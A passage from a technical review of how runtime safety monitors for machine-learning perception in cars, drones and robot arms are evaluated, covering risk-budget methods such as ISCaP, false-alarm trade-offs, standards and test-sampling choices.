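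So the experiment gives no reliable estimate of how this monitor would perform in a town. It does show that the same alarms can look good when a tester scores them frame by frame and bad when they affect how the car drives. The assumptions behind the accident score are easy to find and change, so a developer could repeat the runs with realistic brakes, a following car and a rule for resuming driving.

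### When rejecting a good option does harm

A false alarm only wastes time in the pedestrian experiment, but it can make the vehicle less safe in the third experiment, where a drone has lost track of its position over a city. The drone photographs the ground, and a neural network labels each pixel as road, building, tree and so on. The software then proposes circular landing areas without roads or buildings. The monitor checks each area again at a higher resolution and rejects it if it finds a road or building pixel. If the monitor rejects every area, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is.

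Guerin and colleagues used 70 aerial images and five altered versions of each. When they scored the monitor on the unsafe landing areas it rejected, the Safety Gain was 0.805 and the Residual Hazard 0.195. When they scored it on where the drone landed, the Safety Gain was 0.108 and the Residual Hazard 0.212, so the monitor had removed about a third of the hazard instead of four fifths. The share was lower because the monitor sometimes rejected the only good landing area, and the drone landed somewhere worse. On some images the Safety Gain was negative.

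The drone study does not calculate an Availability Cost, because a drone in an emergency has no mission left to protect. A false alarm can therefore affect only safety, whereas for a car the effect depends on the road and the traffic behind.

### Replaying the same moment with different reactions

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of the same question, using robot arms. It tested monitors for two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. In one example, the robot drops a block in a place that is hard to reach. If it carries on, it keeps trying until time runs out, whereas an early reset would let it finish the task sooner.

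They recorded 1,562 attempts in a simulator, 262 of them failures, and saved the complete state of robot and software every 8 or 10 steps. They then restored 10,083 of these states and continued from each one several times, for 128,340 continuations in all. In each continuation, they either let the robot carry on or first made it open its gripper if necessary and draw back. As a check, they replayed 3,000 saved states, and the arm repeated its original movements exactly each time.

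Whether a failing attempt could still be saved depended on how the robot reacted. In one set of 66 failures, 14 contained a moment from which the robot had at least an even chance of succeeding if it carried on. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also use a scripted recovery. But for a version of the robot with less precise movements, 51 of 87 failures contained such a moment if the robot carried on, and only 41 did if it used the recovery script alone. A monitor that warned at the same moment in all these attempts would be useful in some and harmful in others.

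Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated whether it pays to stop and start again after an alarm. They count costs in resets and derive the highest false-alarm rate at which a monitor still breaks even:

f* = [p / (1 − p)] × [d × c × (T_f − t_d)] / (Δ + C)

Here p is the share of attempts that fail, d is the share of failures the monitor catches, and c is the cost of one time step. T_f is the length of a failed attempt and t_d is the time of the alarm, so the numerator is what the monitor saves by cutting failures short. The denominator is the cost of a false alarm, where Δ is the reset minus the time saved by abandoning the attempt, and C is the expected cost of doing the task again.

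One monitor raised an alarm when the arm had not moved for a while. It caught 88% of failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220. Ending a failure there saved 87 steps, equivalent to about 0.09 resets, while a false alarm wasted the equivalent of about 1.24 resets. Since 14% of attempts failed, the monitor would help only if it raised false alarms in fewer than 1.01% of the successful attempts. It raised them in 7.25%, so using it was worse than running the robot without it. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would help only if its false alarm rate stayed below a limit of 2.0% to 3.3%.

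Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues applied five conventional measures of detection and timing to 15 combinations of monitor and test set, and 61 of the 75 results were favourable. Yet acting on the alarms was not clearly better than ignoring them in any of the 15 combinations. This discrepancy arose partly because every failure ended at the 220-step limit. A score that only counts the steps so far therefore separates failures from successes perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but does not help prevent failures.

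With one of the robots weakened so that it failed more often, however, one monitor did lower the cost in three of six tests. Using the recovery script instead of a reset cut the cost of the alarms by a factor of 3 to 13, but they were still not clearly better than no alarms.

The limit of 2% to 3.3% does not carry over to driving. The robots' failures were time-outs in which nobody was hurt, so an alarm could save only time. An alarm in a car can save a life, which justifies many more false alarms for each failure prevented. But crashes are far rarer than these robots' failures, and under the formula the tolerable false-alarm rate falls as failures become rarer.

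The method does carry over, especially its controls. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared each monitor with random alarms at the same rate, which is close to the control that Chahine and colleagues have yet to run. The monitor beat the random alarms in 5 of the 15 combinations, but a monitor with deliberately reversed scores also beat them in all four of its tests. They also tried a rule that stops every attempt at step 168 regardless of what is happening, and its downside was smaller than that of the monitor for detecting a motionless arm. For the town car, a comparable rule would be to slow down beside every row of parked cars. A learned monitor that prevents no more crashes than that rule, for the same delay, is not worth its complexity.

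### Warnings that do not reach the brakes

In the experiments so far, every alarm produced a reaction, but a driving system may have to choose between manoeuvres proposed by several components. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes software that supervises an existing driving model by checking each planned path against fixed rules and the objects that a separate detector has found. If it rejects all the paths, a vision-language model picks another manoeuvre, such as reversing or passing on the left. For comparison, the paper adds other monitors to the same driving model in CARLA. A monitor's proposal replaces the model's own plan only if it passes the checks and gets a higher score, which covers progress along the route as well as collisions.

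In one scene, animals crossed the road. A monitor based on RSS, the safe-distance formulas from view two, requested braking, but the original plan had the higher score and the car kept going. It braked later and still had a collision. In another scene, a pedestrian was standing in the lane. A monitor that measures the driving model's uncertainty produced a warning, but the car would react only if the warning lasted for three updates in a row. It did not, and the car hit the pedestrian.

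A test on recorded data could have counted both warnings as hits. Without the rules that blocked them, though, the car would react to every brief warning and hardly move. The results over 160 routes show how much interventions can hurt driving performance. A route counts as a success only if the car finishes it without a collision, a time-out or most other violations. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for violations.

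| Driving model | Successful routes | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 63.8% | 66.7 |
| With RSS | 55.6% | 69.5 |
| With speed control along the planned path | 48.8% | 67.7 |
| With uncertainty monitor | 46.3% | 67.6 |
| With AutoAgent0 | 83.8% | 80.7 |

With each of the six alternative monitors tested, including three not shown here, the car completed fewer routes successfully than it did with no monitor. In one run the car correctly braked for an obstacle, then stayed stopped behind it until time ran out. The exact ranking should be treated with some caution, because each system drove each route only once and AutoAgent0's developers set up the competing monitors.

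They also varied the car's reaction to a rejected path while keeping the checks the same. When the car could only brake, it completed 74.0% of routes successfully, with 0.050 collisions per route. When it could also look for a way round, it completed 83.4%, but collisions rose to 0.145 per route. On a sample of 34 routes, the strictest threshold for the checks prevented every collision but left the car stranded on 12 routes, while the threshold they chose led to two collisions and two time-outs. Which setting is better depends on how the safety requirement ranks avoiding collisions against completing routes, and a success rate that combines the two hides that decision.

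### One score for monitor, reaction and vehicle

An obvious objection is that such a score depends on the rest of the vehicle as well as the monitor. With the crossing animals, RSS output the right reaction, but the rule for choosing between plans overruled it. A supplier could fairly say that its product had worked. The same monitor would get a different Safety Gain in a car with stronger brakes, a better detector or a more cautious planner, so a carmaker cannot take the figure from a data sheet. A poor result also does not show whether the alarm, the reaction or the rule between them was at fault. Guerin and colleagues concede much of this. They write that their measures are valid only for a particular model and design domain, and they do not think an evaluation independent of both is realistic for safety-critical systems.

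But the safety requirement also applies to the whole vehicle. The car must not hit pedestrians, even if the monitor gave a correct warning that failed to prevent the collision. If the monitor's benefit depends on the brakes, a score that stays the same when the brakes change cannot fully measure that benefit. For the same reason, the monitor's coverage, the share of crashes it prevents, has to be measured again when the driving software changes.

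A developer can still learn about the monitor and the reaction separately. Changing only the monitor shows which one suits that car, and changing only the reaction shows whether useful alarms were handled badly. Counts of errors and warnings help to find the cause of a bad result, but the pedestrian experiment showed that they are a poor substitute for comparing the vehicle with and without the monitor.

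Guerin and colleagues define Residual Hazard but set no limit for it, so the comparison has no pass mark. A monitor that halves the number of crashes may still leave far too many. To set a limit, the developer has to decide how much risk the whole vehicle may pose and how much of that risk may come from pedestrians whom both the detector and the monitor have missed.

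## View four: give the monitor a share of the vehicle's risk budget

On the fourth view, the developer first decides how often the whole vehicle may cause harm, then divides that rate among the things that can go wrong, and works out from each share how well the detector, the monitor and the brakes have to perform. SMIRK's developers worked in the reverse order, borrowing their 93% accuracy target first and checking it afterwards.

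*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the gap with a published template for safety cases. The template includes a sample claim that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and another that a component, the detector, correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. It does not explain how the detection rate affects the crash rate. The paper's own template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), supplies the steps that connect the two.

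### From a crash rate to a miss rate

ISCaP starts with a limit on the probability that, at a randomly chosen moment of driving, the car is in a crash caused by a misperception. A misperception is a model error in a perception component, such as a failure to detect a pedestrian. The limit assumes that the rest of the car works as designed, so crashes due to worn brakes, for example, need a separate risk budget.

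Engineers then divide the limit among "hazardous misperception patterns". Each pattern combines a driving situation with the sequences of errors that would lead to a crash. In one example, the car is waiting to turn left, and the dangerous sequences are those in which the detector overlooks an oncoming vehicle, or misjudges its position, for long enough that the car starts to turn. The patterns must not overlap, or their shares would not add up, so engineers define an extra pattern wherever two overlap.

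A residual share of the budget covers crashes that fit no pattern. Salay and colleagues suggest basing it on a US list of pre-crash scenarios that accounts for 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which leaves 0.6%. But the list describes crashes by human drivers, and an automated car may crash in ways that people rarely do.

The share of each pattern is the product of three numbers:

- the exposure E, which is how often the situation arises;
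- the misperception rate M, which is how often a dangerous sequence of errors occurs in that situation;
- the crash rate C, which is how often such a sequence ends in a crash.

If B is the overall limit and R the residual, the budget balances when

B ≥ R + Σ (E × M × C)

where the sum runs over all the patterns. Engineers can estimate C by simulating the situation, inserting the errors and counting the crashes, or they can set it to 1 to be safe. They also have to show that each pattern includes every sequence of errors that could cause a crash in its situation. Otherwise some crashes would not appear in the sum at all.

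### Conditions that affect only perception

A good detector seldom produces a dangerous sequence of errors, so M is hard to measure directly. But its errors cluster in certain conditions, such as glare, rain or unusually shaped objects. ISCaP calls these "perception-only" conditions because they make errors more likely without changing how the car moves. The misperception rate is then a weighted sum over the conditions:

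M = Σ (share of situations with the condition × misperception rate in that condition)

The shares can come from sources unrelated to the car. Weather services record how often it rains, and sales figures show which colours of car are common. Conditions such as rain need more care, because rain also makes the road slippery. Salay and colleagues note that rain is more likely to spoil the view when the road has little grip. Engineers would therefore have to include the slippery road in the driving situation and the poor view in the perception-only condition, and allow for the correlation between them.

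A detector's test measures errors on single images, so sequences of errors must also be related to single-image errors. If rain blurs each image separately, the errors are roughly independent, and the probability of ten misses in a row is the probability of one miss raised to the tenth power. If an oncoming car's paint reflects laser light badly, the detector will probably miss that car in every image. The formula that relates single-image errors to sequences can therefore differ between conditions.

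This chain produces a set of test measures that Salay and colleagues call "risk-aware". Each is the rate of one kind of dangerous error in one situation and one condition, such as missed vehicles within 20 m, in rain, while the car waits to turn left. The danger-weighted scores in view one also ignore harmless errors, but a tester has to choose the weights. In ISCaP, the patterns determine which errors count, and the budget limits how many of them the detector may make.

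### The stopped-car example

Salay and colleagues worked through one pattern in full, using the stopped car from the first section. Their automated car drives at up to 40 km/h in a small German city on clear summer days. A detector called PointPillars looks for vehicles in laser scans ten times a second. Using physics and simulation, they worked out that once the tracking software has lost the stopped car after nine misses, five more scans without braking, or about half a second, could be enough to cause a crash. They therefore treated any approach with at least 14 misses as dangerous, whether or not the misses were consecutive.

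A car that brakes comfortably from 40 km/h takes 5.5 seconds to stop, which is 55 scans. If the detector misses the stopped car with probability p in each scan, independently of the others, the probability of at least 14 misses is

M = Σ C(55, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(55 − k), for k = 14 to 55

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k scans out of 55. To find p, Salay and colleagues tested the detector on scans with a car ahead. They treated crowded scenes, with more than ten objects within 40 m, as a separate perception-only condition, and added a margin for the limited number of scans.

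| | Uncrowded | Crowded |
|---|---|---|
| Scans tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Miss rate with 99% margin | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of at least 14 misses in 55 | 0.0000115 | 0.00206 |
| Share of scenes, with margin | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution to M | 0.0000112 | 0.0000886 |

The two contributions give M = 0.0000998, or about one dangerous approach in 10,000. For the exposure, Salay and colleagues assumed a stopped car at every intersection and 500 m between intersections, and they set the crash rate to 1. The resulting bound is 2.20 × 10⁻⁷, plus a residual they did not quantify.

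That number applies to each tenth of a second. An hour of driving contains 36,000 of those, so the upper bound is 0.008 crashes per hour, or one every 126 hours. The real rate could be much lower because the bound rests on several cautious assumptions, but the bound alone is too high to justify accepting a car.

The bound may also be too low because it relies on the assumption that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues concede that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably miss it every time. If one stopped car in 1,000 were of a kind that the detector never recognised, the average miss rate would rise by only a tenth of a percentage point, which would be hard to detect in a test on single scans. But M would be at least 0.001, ten times the figure in the case study.

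### An illustrative budget for a monitor

ISCaP sets a risk budget for a perception component but does not give a monitor its own share. The extension below applies the same reasoning to the town car, using invented numbers throughout.

Suppose that once in every 100 hours, a pedestrian steps in front of the car so that it will hit her unless it brakes. At one in 1,000 of these hazardous crossings, the detector fails for long enough that the car would not brake in time. Without a monitor, every such failure ends in a crash, so the crash rate is

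0.01 per hour × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵ per hour

or one crash in 100,000 hours. Suppose the developer has set aside 10⁻⁷ per hour for crashes of this kind, or one in 10 million hours. If K is the coverage that the monitor and the brakes achieve together, then

10⁻⁵ × (1 − K) ≤ 10⁻⁷

and K must be at least 99%.

A crash is prevented only if the monitor raises an alarm, the alarm comes early enough, and the brakes stop the car. One way to divide the 99% is as follows.

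| Step | Required rate | Cases left out of 1,000 detector failures |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor raises an alarm | 99.7% | 997 |
| The alarm comes in time | 99.7% of alarms | 994 |
| The brakes stop the car | 99.6% of timely alarms | 990 |

The product is 0.997 × 0.997 × 0.996 ≈ 0.990. The monitor now has a minimum recall of 99.7%, derived from the vehicle's safety requirement. This is a demanding target, given that SelfOracle raised an alarm before 77% of failures in its simulator test. If a monitor in this car had the same recall, and every alarm came in time and the brakes always worked, the car would still crash 23 times as often as the budget allows.

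The developer can relax the pass mark by reducing risk elsewhere. If the detector failed at one hazardous crossing in 2,000, 98% coverage would be enough. Driving more slowly past parked cars would lower the exposure, because fewer pedestrians would step out within the car's stopping distance.

The budget also needs separate shares for crashes in which the detector works but the car has too little room to stop, as apparently happened in Santa Monica, and for rear-end crashes caused by braking on a false alarm. If a developer left out the false-alarm crashes, a monitor that brakes far too often could still meet the budget.

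The budget also treats all crashes alike. If a slightly late alarm reduced the speed of a collision from 30 km/h to 8 km/h, the calculation above would still count it as a complete failure. ISCaP has the same limitation in its basic form. Salay and colleagues suggest running a parallel calculation for each level of severity, which would account for the lower speed but require several times as many estimates.

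### When the factors are not independent

Multiplying the three rates is exact if testers measure each one only on cases that passed the previous step, with timeliness measured on real alarms and braking on alarms that came in time. In practice, different teams may test each step separately, for example by triggering the brakes with an artificial alarm.

Dependence between the three steps can only help, provided that all the teams use the same 1,000 detector failures. The monitor then misses 3 of them, the alarm would be late in 3, and the brakes would be too weak in 4. If these are all different cases, the car crashes 10 times and the coverage is 99.0%. If they overlap as much as possible, it crashes only 4 times and the coverage is 99.6%.

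Dependence between the monitor and the detector is much more dangerous. Suppose the team responsible for the monitor measures its recall by switching off the detector at random and seeing whether the monitor notices each pedestrian. It does so 99.7% of the time. On the road, however, the detector does not fail at random. A tenth of its failures involve people in dark coats at dusk, and the monitor, which learned from the same images, overlooks half of them. Its recall on real failures is

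0.9 × 0.997 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.947

and the coverage falls to 94.1%. The crash rate is then 5.9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, about six times the budget, although every team met its pass mark. The brakes can have the same problem. If the detector fails mostly in heavy rain, a braking test on a dry track says little about the crossings where the car will need the monitor.

### The same calculation for an aircraft

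Aviation engineers have long set maximum failure rates for hardware, but they do not normally do so for software. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, extends the practice to a neural network in a system that warns pilots when their aircraft is taxiing towards a no-entry sign. Missing a sign counts as a minor failure because the pilots are also looking out for it. US guidance allows a failure of that severity once in 1,000 flight hours. Pai divides this allowance among the parts of the system and arrives at a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ unreported signs per taxi operation for the learned component.

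The component examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches. That number allows for the aircraft's speed and braking, and for 3 seconds in which the pilot reacts, so the requirement for a timely warning is already part of it. The component reports a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of the 12 images, so it fails if the network misses 7 or more. With a miss rate of p per image, the probability of failure is

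Σ C(12, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(12 − k), for k = 7 to 12

This reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai rounds down and requires a miss rate of at most 0.1. At 0.1, the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A recall of 90% on single images is therefore enough for a system that may miss only one sign in 5,000.

A carmaker could use the same method for a monitor that has to flag a danger in several images before the car brakes. But here too the result holds only if misses are independent, and successive images of one sign are very similar. Suppose the network misses one sign in 1,000 in every image, perhaps because the paint has faded, and always recognises the rest. Its miss rate per image is 0.1%, a hundredth of the rate allowed, but it fails to report signs five times as often as the limit allows.

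Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent. According to Pai, the formula can therefore be used to set requirements but not to verify them, and testers have to check the component on real sequences of images. Such a test would reveal the faded signs if it included enough of them. Pai also leaves out false detections for now and says this makes the requirements too optimistic.

### Two monitors that start from the hazard

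*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* applies ISCaP to a car with a monitor that learns rules about the conditions in which a camera-based detector is unreliable. The monitor sorted a large set of driving images into ten groups by weather, road type, time of day, and properties such as brightness and contrast. It classed the detector as unreliable in two of the groups, one of which is typified by a dark, low-contrast image of a city street on a clear night. Because people can read the rules, engineers can exclude those conditions from the operational design domain. The car also uses the rules while driving to raise an alarm when it encounters such conditions.

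The safety case reuses ISCaP's scenario of one stopped car every 500 m. It puts the detector's miss rate in the remaining eight groups at 23% and assumes that a single missed image leads to a crash, whereas ISCaP requires 14 misses. The resulting crash probability is 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ for each tenth of a second. At 40 km/h, the vehicle would pass 80 stopped cars an hour and hit about 18 of them, which is worse than any detector in use. The 23% also seems far too high for dangerous misses, which made up only about 0.5% of the images in the monitor's own test. The paper leaves it to a human expert to decide whether the calculated risk is acceptable.

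The monitor has no share of this budget. The paper tests it separately, using Guerin and colleagues' three measures, and compares it with other monitors on the same task. The results for dangerous misses are below.

| Monitor | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 |
| Neural network | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 |
| Readable rules | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.032 |

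The monitor with readable rules rarely interrupted the car, but it caught none of the dangerous misses. The paper attributes the low gain to engineers having already excluded the worst conditions, which left little to gain. But some dangerous misses remained, and even random alarms caught a few. (Safety Gain and Residual Hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor, and here they do not, so small differences between the rows mean little.) In a risk budget, this monitor would have zero coverage. It would leave the crash rate unchanged, and the safety case would have to rest on the detector and the restricted design domain.

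*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) builds the link to the hazard into the monitor itself. The car, a Volkswagen ID.3, has one perception model that uses a camera and another that uses a laser scanner. A "function monitor" compares the objects the two models report, but only inside a "safe zone" around the car, which it recalculates continuously from the car's speed, steering angle, braking distance and size. It raises an alarm if the models disagree about an object's type, distance or dimensions by more than the tolerances derived from the hazard analysis.

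The zone is a simple way to separate dangerous errors from harmless ones. The car stops if the two models disagree about an object within braking distance, but not if they disagree about a woman on the pavement 60 m away. In a car park test, the team put a poster of a car on a box in the vehicle's path. The camera model classified it as a truck, while the laser model detected no vehicle. When the box entered the safe zone, the monitor triggered an emergency stop.

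But Aslam and colleagues do not publish the tolerances or explain how they calculated them from the hazard analysis, so an outsider cannot tell whether a 1 m disagreement about a pedestrian's position would set off an alarm, or why. Their evaluation, which they describe as qualitative, gives no recall or false-alarm rate. The design also requires a majority of models to confirm each object, and two models cannot form a majority when they disagree. If both miss the same pedestrian, they agree, and this monitor raises no alarm. A second monitor in the same car checks for unusual scenes and did flag a person lying on the ground. The car is meant to respond by switching to a simpler perception system without machine learning, but the team has not yet validated that switch.

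To turn this design into a risk budget, its developers would have to estimate how often the two models fail together inside the safe zone and how often a disagreement within the tolerances still leads to a crash.

### What standards and UN rules ask for

None of the main documents on automated driving gives a monitor a numerical pass mark. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) does cover monitoring during operation. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) derives three criteria from it and from AMLAS: a signal the car can compute while driving, an ability to detect anomalies, and a safety indicator that stays up to date. These criteria are the paper's interpretation, and it notes that safety standards describe outcomes without prescribing methods. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios for Safety Assurance* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) likewise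 finds that ISO/PAS 8800 specifies what developers must achieve but not how they should verify and quantify it.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, takes a similar approach. It requires a safety case supported by evidence and sets no pass/fail figures for safety.

Countries at the United Nations adopted the first global rules for fully automated vehicles on 24 June 2026 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). An automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, and manufacturers have to support this with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads (UN News, 2026). The rules do not reduce that comparison to one number. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, notes that it relies on a safety case instead of a single performance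 threshold. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation, has a record of the March 2026 session that similarly describes the drafts as depending more on safety management, the safety case and reports from vehicles in service than on strict pass/fail tests.

These texts come closest to covering monitors in their documentation requirements for manufacturers. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an amendment proposed in June, concerns how a driving system responds to failures, such as by using a fallback mode, relying on redundant or diverse systems, or switching off some automated functions. A learned monitor could be part of any of these responses, but the proposal does not specify how many failures it would have to catch.

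As of December 2026, the new UN Regulation for approving autonomous vehicles is not yet in force. The Secretary-General received the draft, which is to become Regulation No. 185, on 28 July (United Nations, 2026). It will be adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of the notification, so the earliest possible date is late January 2027. In September, officials were still revising the guidance on how to interpret the rules, according to a GlobalAutoRegs record. A narrower rule on automated lane keeping, Regulation No. 157, has been in force since January 2021 (United Nations, 2020).

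A developer who wants a risk budget therefore has to choose the top figure. Pai could begin with a published limit for a failure of known severity, but a carmaker has to decide how often a competent human driver would hit a pedestrian on the same streets, how much better the car should be, and what share of the remaining crashes may come from pedestrians the detector misses. Regulators may question those choices when they examine the safety case, but they do not make them in advance.

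### How far to trust the result

Critics of such budgets can object that the inputs are uncertain. Nobody knows exactly how often pedestrians step in front of automated cars, or how often a detector fails when they do. Salay and colleagues assumed a stopped car at every intersection because they had no measurement. In the town example, the required coverage changes a great deal if both invented rates are off by a factor of about three.

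| Hazardous crossings | Detector failures | Crashes per hour without monitor | Coverage needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 300 hours | 1 in 3,000 crossings | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 91% |
| 1 in 100 hours | 1 in 1,000 crossings | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 99% |
| 1 in 30 hours | 1 in 300 crossings | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.9% |

The monitor and brakes are allowed to fail in about 90 out of 1,000 cases in the first row and in about 1 out of 1,000 in the last. A safety case that gave only the middle row would make the pass mark look far more certain than it is. ISCaP's bound of 2.20 × 10⁻⁷ also looks too certain. It is given to three significant digits, but the residual is unknown and one kind of unrecognisable car could multiply the result by ten. Salay and colleagues used confidence intervals for some of their inputs and say the whole argument needs a more systematic treatment of confidence.

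Defenders can reply that a pass mark chosen without a budget relies on the same unknown rates but leaves them unstated. If a developer of the town car decides that 95% coverage is good enough, the car will crash 5 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour under the middle assumptions. The developer has then either accepted five times as many crashes as the budget allows or assumed that hazardous crossings are five times rarer. Nobody can challenge that assumption if it isn't written down. SMIRK's limit of 7% missed pedestrians also implies some unstated rate of collisions.

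The reply is a convincing defence of doing the calculation, but it does not make the answer more accurate. A budget is poor evidence that a car will have only one such crash in 10 million hours. A careful developer would publish the range as well as the middle value and set the pass mark near the strict end of that range, at least until test drives, and later cars in service, provide better data.

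A budget can be useful even with rough inputs, because it shows which input matters most. In the stopped-car example, crowded scenes account for almost nine tenths of M, although the detector did slightly better in them than elsewhere. Their share is so large because testing only 67 crowded scans leaves a wide margin. If the same detector were tested on 1,479 crowded scans and had the same measured miss rate, the whole bound would fall by nearly 90%.

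## Which driving conditions to test, and how much testing is enough

Testing more crowded scenes would tighten the bound in the stopped-car example, but it would not show whether the developer had chosen the right scenes. Testers choose scenes in different ways, and each way supports a different kind of claim. Some want a sample that mirrors ordinary driving, while others create hazards they already know about or have a program search for situations that the monitor handles badly.

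### Ordinary driving, injected faults and guided searches

In a random sample of ordinary driving, each condition appears about as often as it does on the road, so the share of cases the monitor gets wrong directly estimates its error rate. This works well for false alarms, because a monitor that makes ten judgements a second can be checked 36,000 times in one uneventful hour. Misses are much harder to measure this way, because ordinary driving includes few cases in which the monitor should raise an alarm. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, describe real driving datasets as almost entirely uneventful. In the town example from view four, a test team would have to drive for 100,000 hours, on average, to see one case in which the car needs its monitor.

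Testers can cause failures themselves instead of waiting for them. They can blur the camera image, delete a pedestrian from the detector's output, or pull a dummy into the road. This gives them hundreds of hazards in a short time, and they can repeat each one exactly. These tests can show that the monitor raises an alarm in, say, 90% of cases when a particular fault occurs, but they don't measure how often that fault occurs.

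The way testers inject a fault can also favour one monitor over another. Suppose they delete the box around a pedestrian the detector found. The detector's hidden layers still show a normal response, so a monitor that reads those layers gets no sign of the fault. A monitor that compares the boxes with a laser scan will catch it easily. On the road, where the detector itself misses pedestrians, the two monitors might do equally well.

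A guided search, such as EvoEye's, uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next ones, and it can find weaknesses that nobody thought to test. But it keeps returning to conditions where the monitor fails, so the share of failures among its runs is a poor estimate of how often the monitor would fail on the road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, makes the same point about any scenarios that testers select to expose failures. A search that finds no failures is only weak evidence that the monitor is safe, since a better search might have found some.

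### Reweighting results by exposure

Testers can calculate rates from injected faults if they know how common each condition is. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, two monitors are each tested on 100 detector failures by day, 100 at night and 100 in heavy rain.

| | Day | Night | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of monitor A | 70% | 90% | 98% |
| Recall of monitor B | 95% | 85% | 60% |
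| Share of hazardous crossings | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| Detector failures per 1,000 crossings | 0.75 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| Share of all detector failures | 60% | 27% | 13% |

Over the 300 test cases, A catches 86% of the failures and B catches 80%, so A looks better. But a third of the test cases are in heavy rain, compared with 13% of the failures on the road. Weighting each recall by its share of the failures gives

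A: 0.60 × 70% + 0.27 × 90% + 0.13 × 98% = 79%

B: 0.60 × 95% + 0.27 × 85% + 0.13 × 60% = 88%

The ranking reverses, and a car with monitor A would leave about 1.7 times as many failures without an alarm.

The right weight for each condition is its share of detector failures, which depends on how often the car encounters that condition and how often the detector fails in it. Weighting by share of crossings alone would give 74% for A and 93% for B, but those figures assume the detector is equally reliable in every condition. The ranking also depends on the town. In a town where heavy rain caused more than about 27% of the failures, with the share at night unchanged, A would be ahead again.

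Reweighting lets a tester study rare conditions closely without exaggerating their importance. It works for cases found by a guided search only if someone can say how likely each case is in normal driving. It also leaves out any condition missing from the table.

### Inputs that nobody can sample

An out-of-distribution monitor is supposed to catch the conditions missing from the table. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues argue in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) that nobody can defensibly estimate such a monitor's detection rate, because an estimate requires a representative sample. A tester can draw one from inside the intended scope, such as public streets in Germany, but outside that scope there are infinitely many possible inputs and no list to sample from. The tester can therefore measure how often the monitor rejects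 inputs it should accept, and can compare two monitors on the same unusual images, but cannot say what share of all out-of-scope inputs either would catch.

Their example is a component that recognises stop signs. It may miss at most 0.2% of them without a warning, and the developer must show this with 99.99% confidence. Each addition to the argument changes how often the component may fail within its scope.

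| What the argument takes into account | Highest failure rate allowed within scope |
|---|---|
| Tests on German streets only | 0.20% |
| Also 0.05% of uses outside the scope | 0.15% |
| Also a monitor for failures within the scope | 0.21% |
| Also a check of the car's location | 0.25% |

The second row is stricter because Kläs and colleagues assume that the component always fails outside its scope, since no test can show otherwise. Out-of-scope use at a rate of one in 2,000 therefore takes up a quarter of the allowance. In the third row, the monitor caught 85 of about 200 failures, or 42%, but a sample that small supports a claim of only 30% at such high confidence.

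The location check in the last row compares the car's satellite position with the German border. Kläs and colleagues assume that half of the out-of-scope uses happen abroad and that the check detects 99% of those, so it detects 49.5% of all out-of-scope uses. Both assumed figures are illustrative, but a developer could estimate them from fleet records and the accuracy of the receiver. They still recommend monitors for unusual inputs as a last line of defence, but don't count any benefit from them in the calculation.

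The argument is most convincing for inputs that nobody has foreseen. For a foreseen condition such as snow, the developer of the town car could look up how often it occurs, measure how many snowy images the monitor rejects, and claim credit in the same way as for the border. A company with cars already in service could also draw a random sample of their images and have people mark those outside the scope. If one image in 2,000 were outside it, they would have to look through about 600,000 images to find 300 examples. The sample would also cover only past conditions, and future unforeseen inputs might be different.

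### Searching for the edge of a hazard

Developers can also start by identifying which detector errors the vehicle cannot tolerate, whatever their cause. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for this called MLCSHE. It searches for the boundary between combinations of scenario and detector output that lead to a hazard and those that do not.

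Each test case has two parts, which together are described by 29 numbers. The first part is the scenario, which sets the road, the route, the number of pedestrians, the time of day and the weather. The second is an invented sequence of detector outputs with up to two objects, specifying what each object is, when it appears and disappears, and how its bounding box moves across the image. Pylot, an open-source driving system, then drives the car in the CARLA simulator, using the invented outputs in place of its detector's own. A case is unsafe if the car comes within 1.5 m of the vehicle in front.

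MLCSHE keeps one population of scenarios and another of output sequences. It tries scenarios with output sequences, keeps the most promising members, and mixes and alters them to produce the next generation. Splitting the search this way is easier than searching all 29 numbers together.

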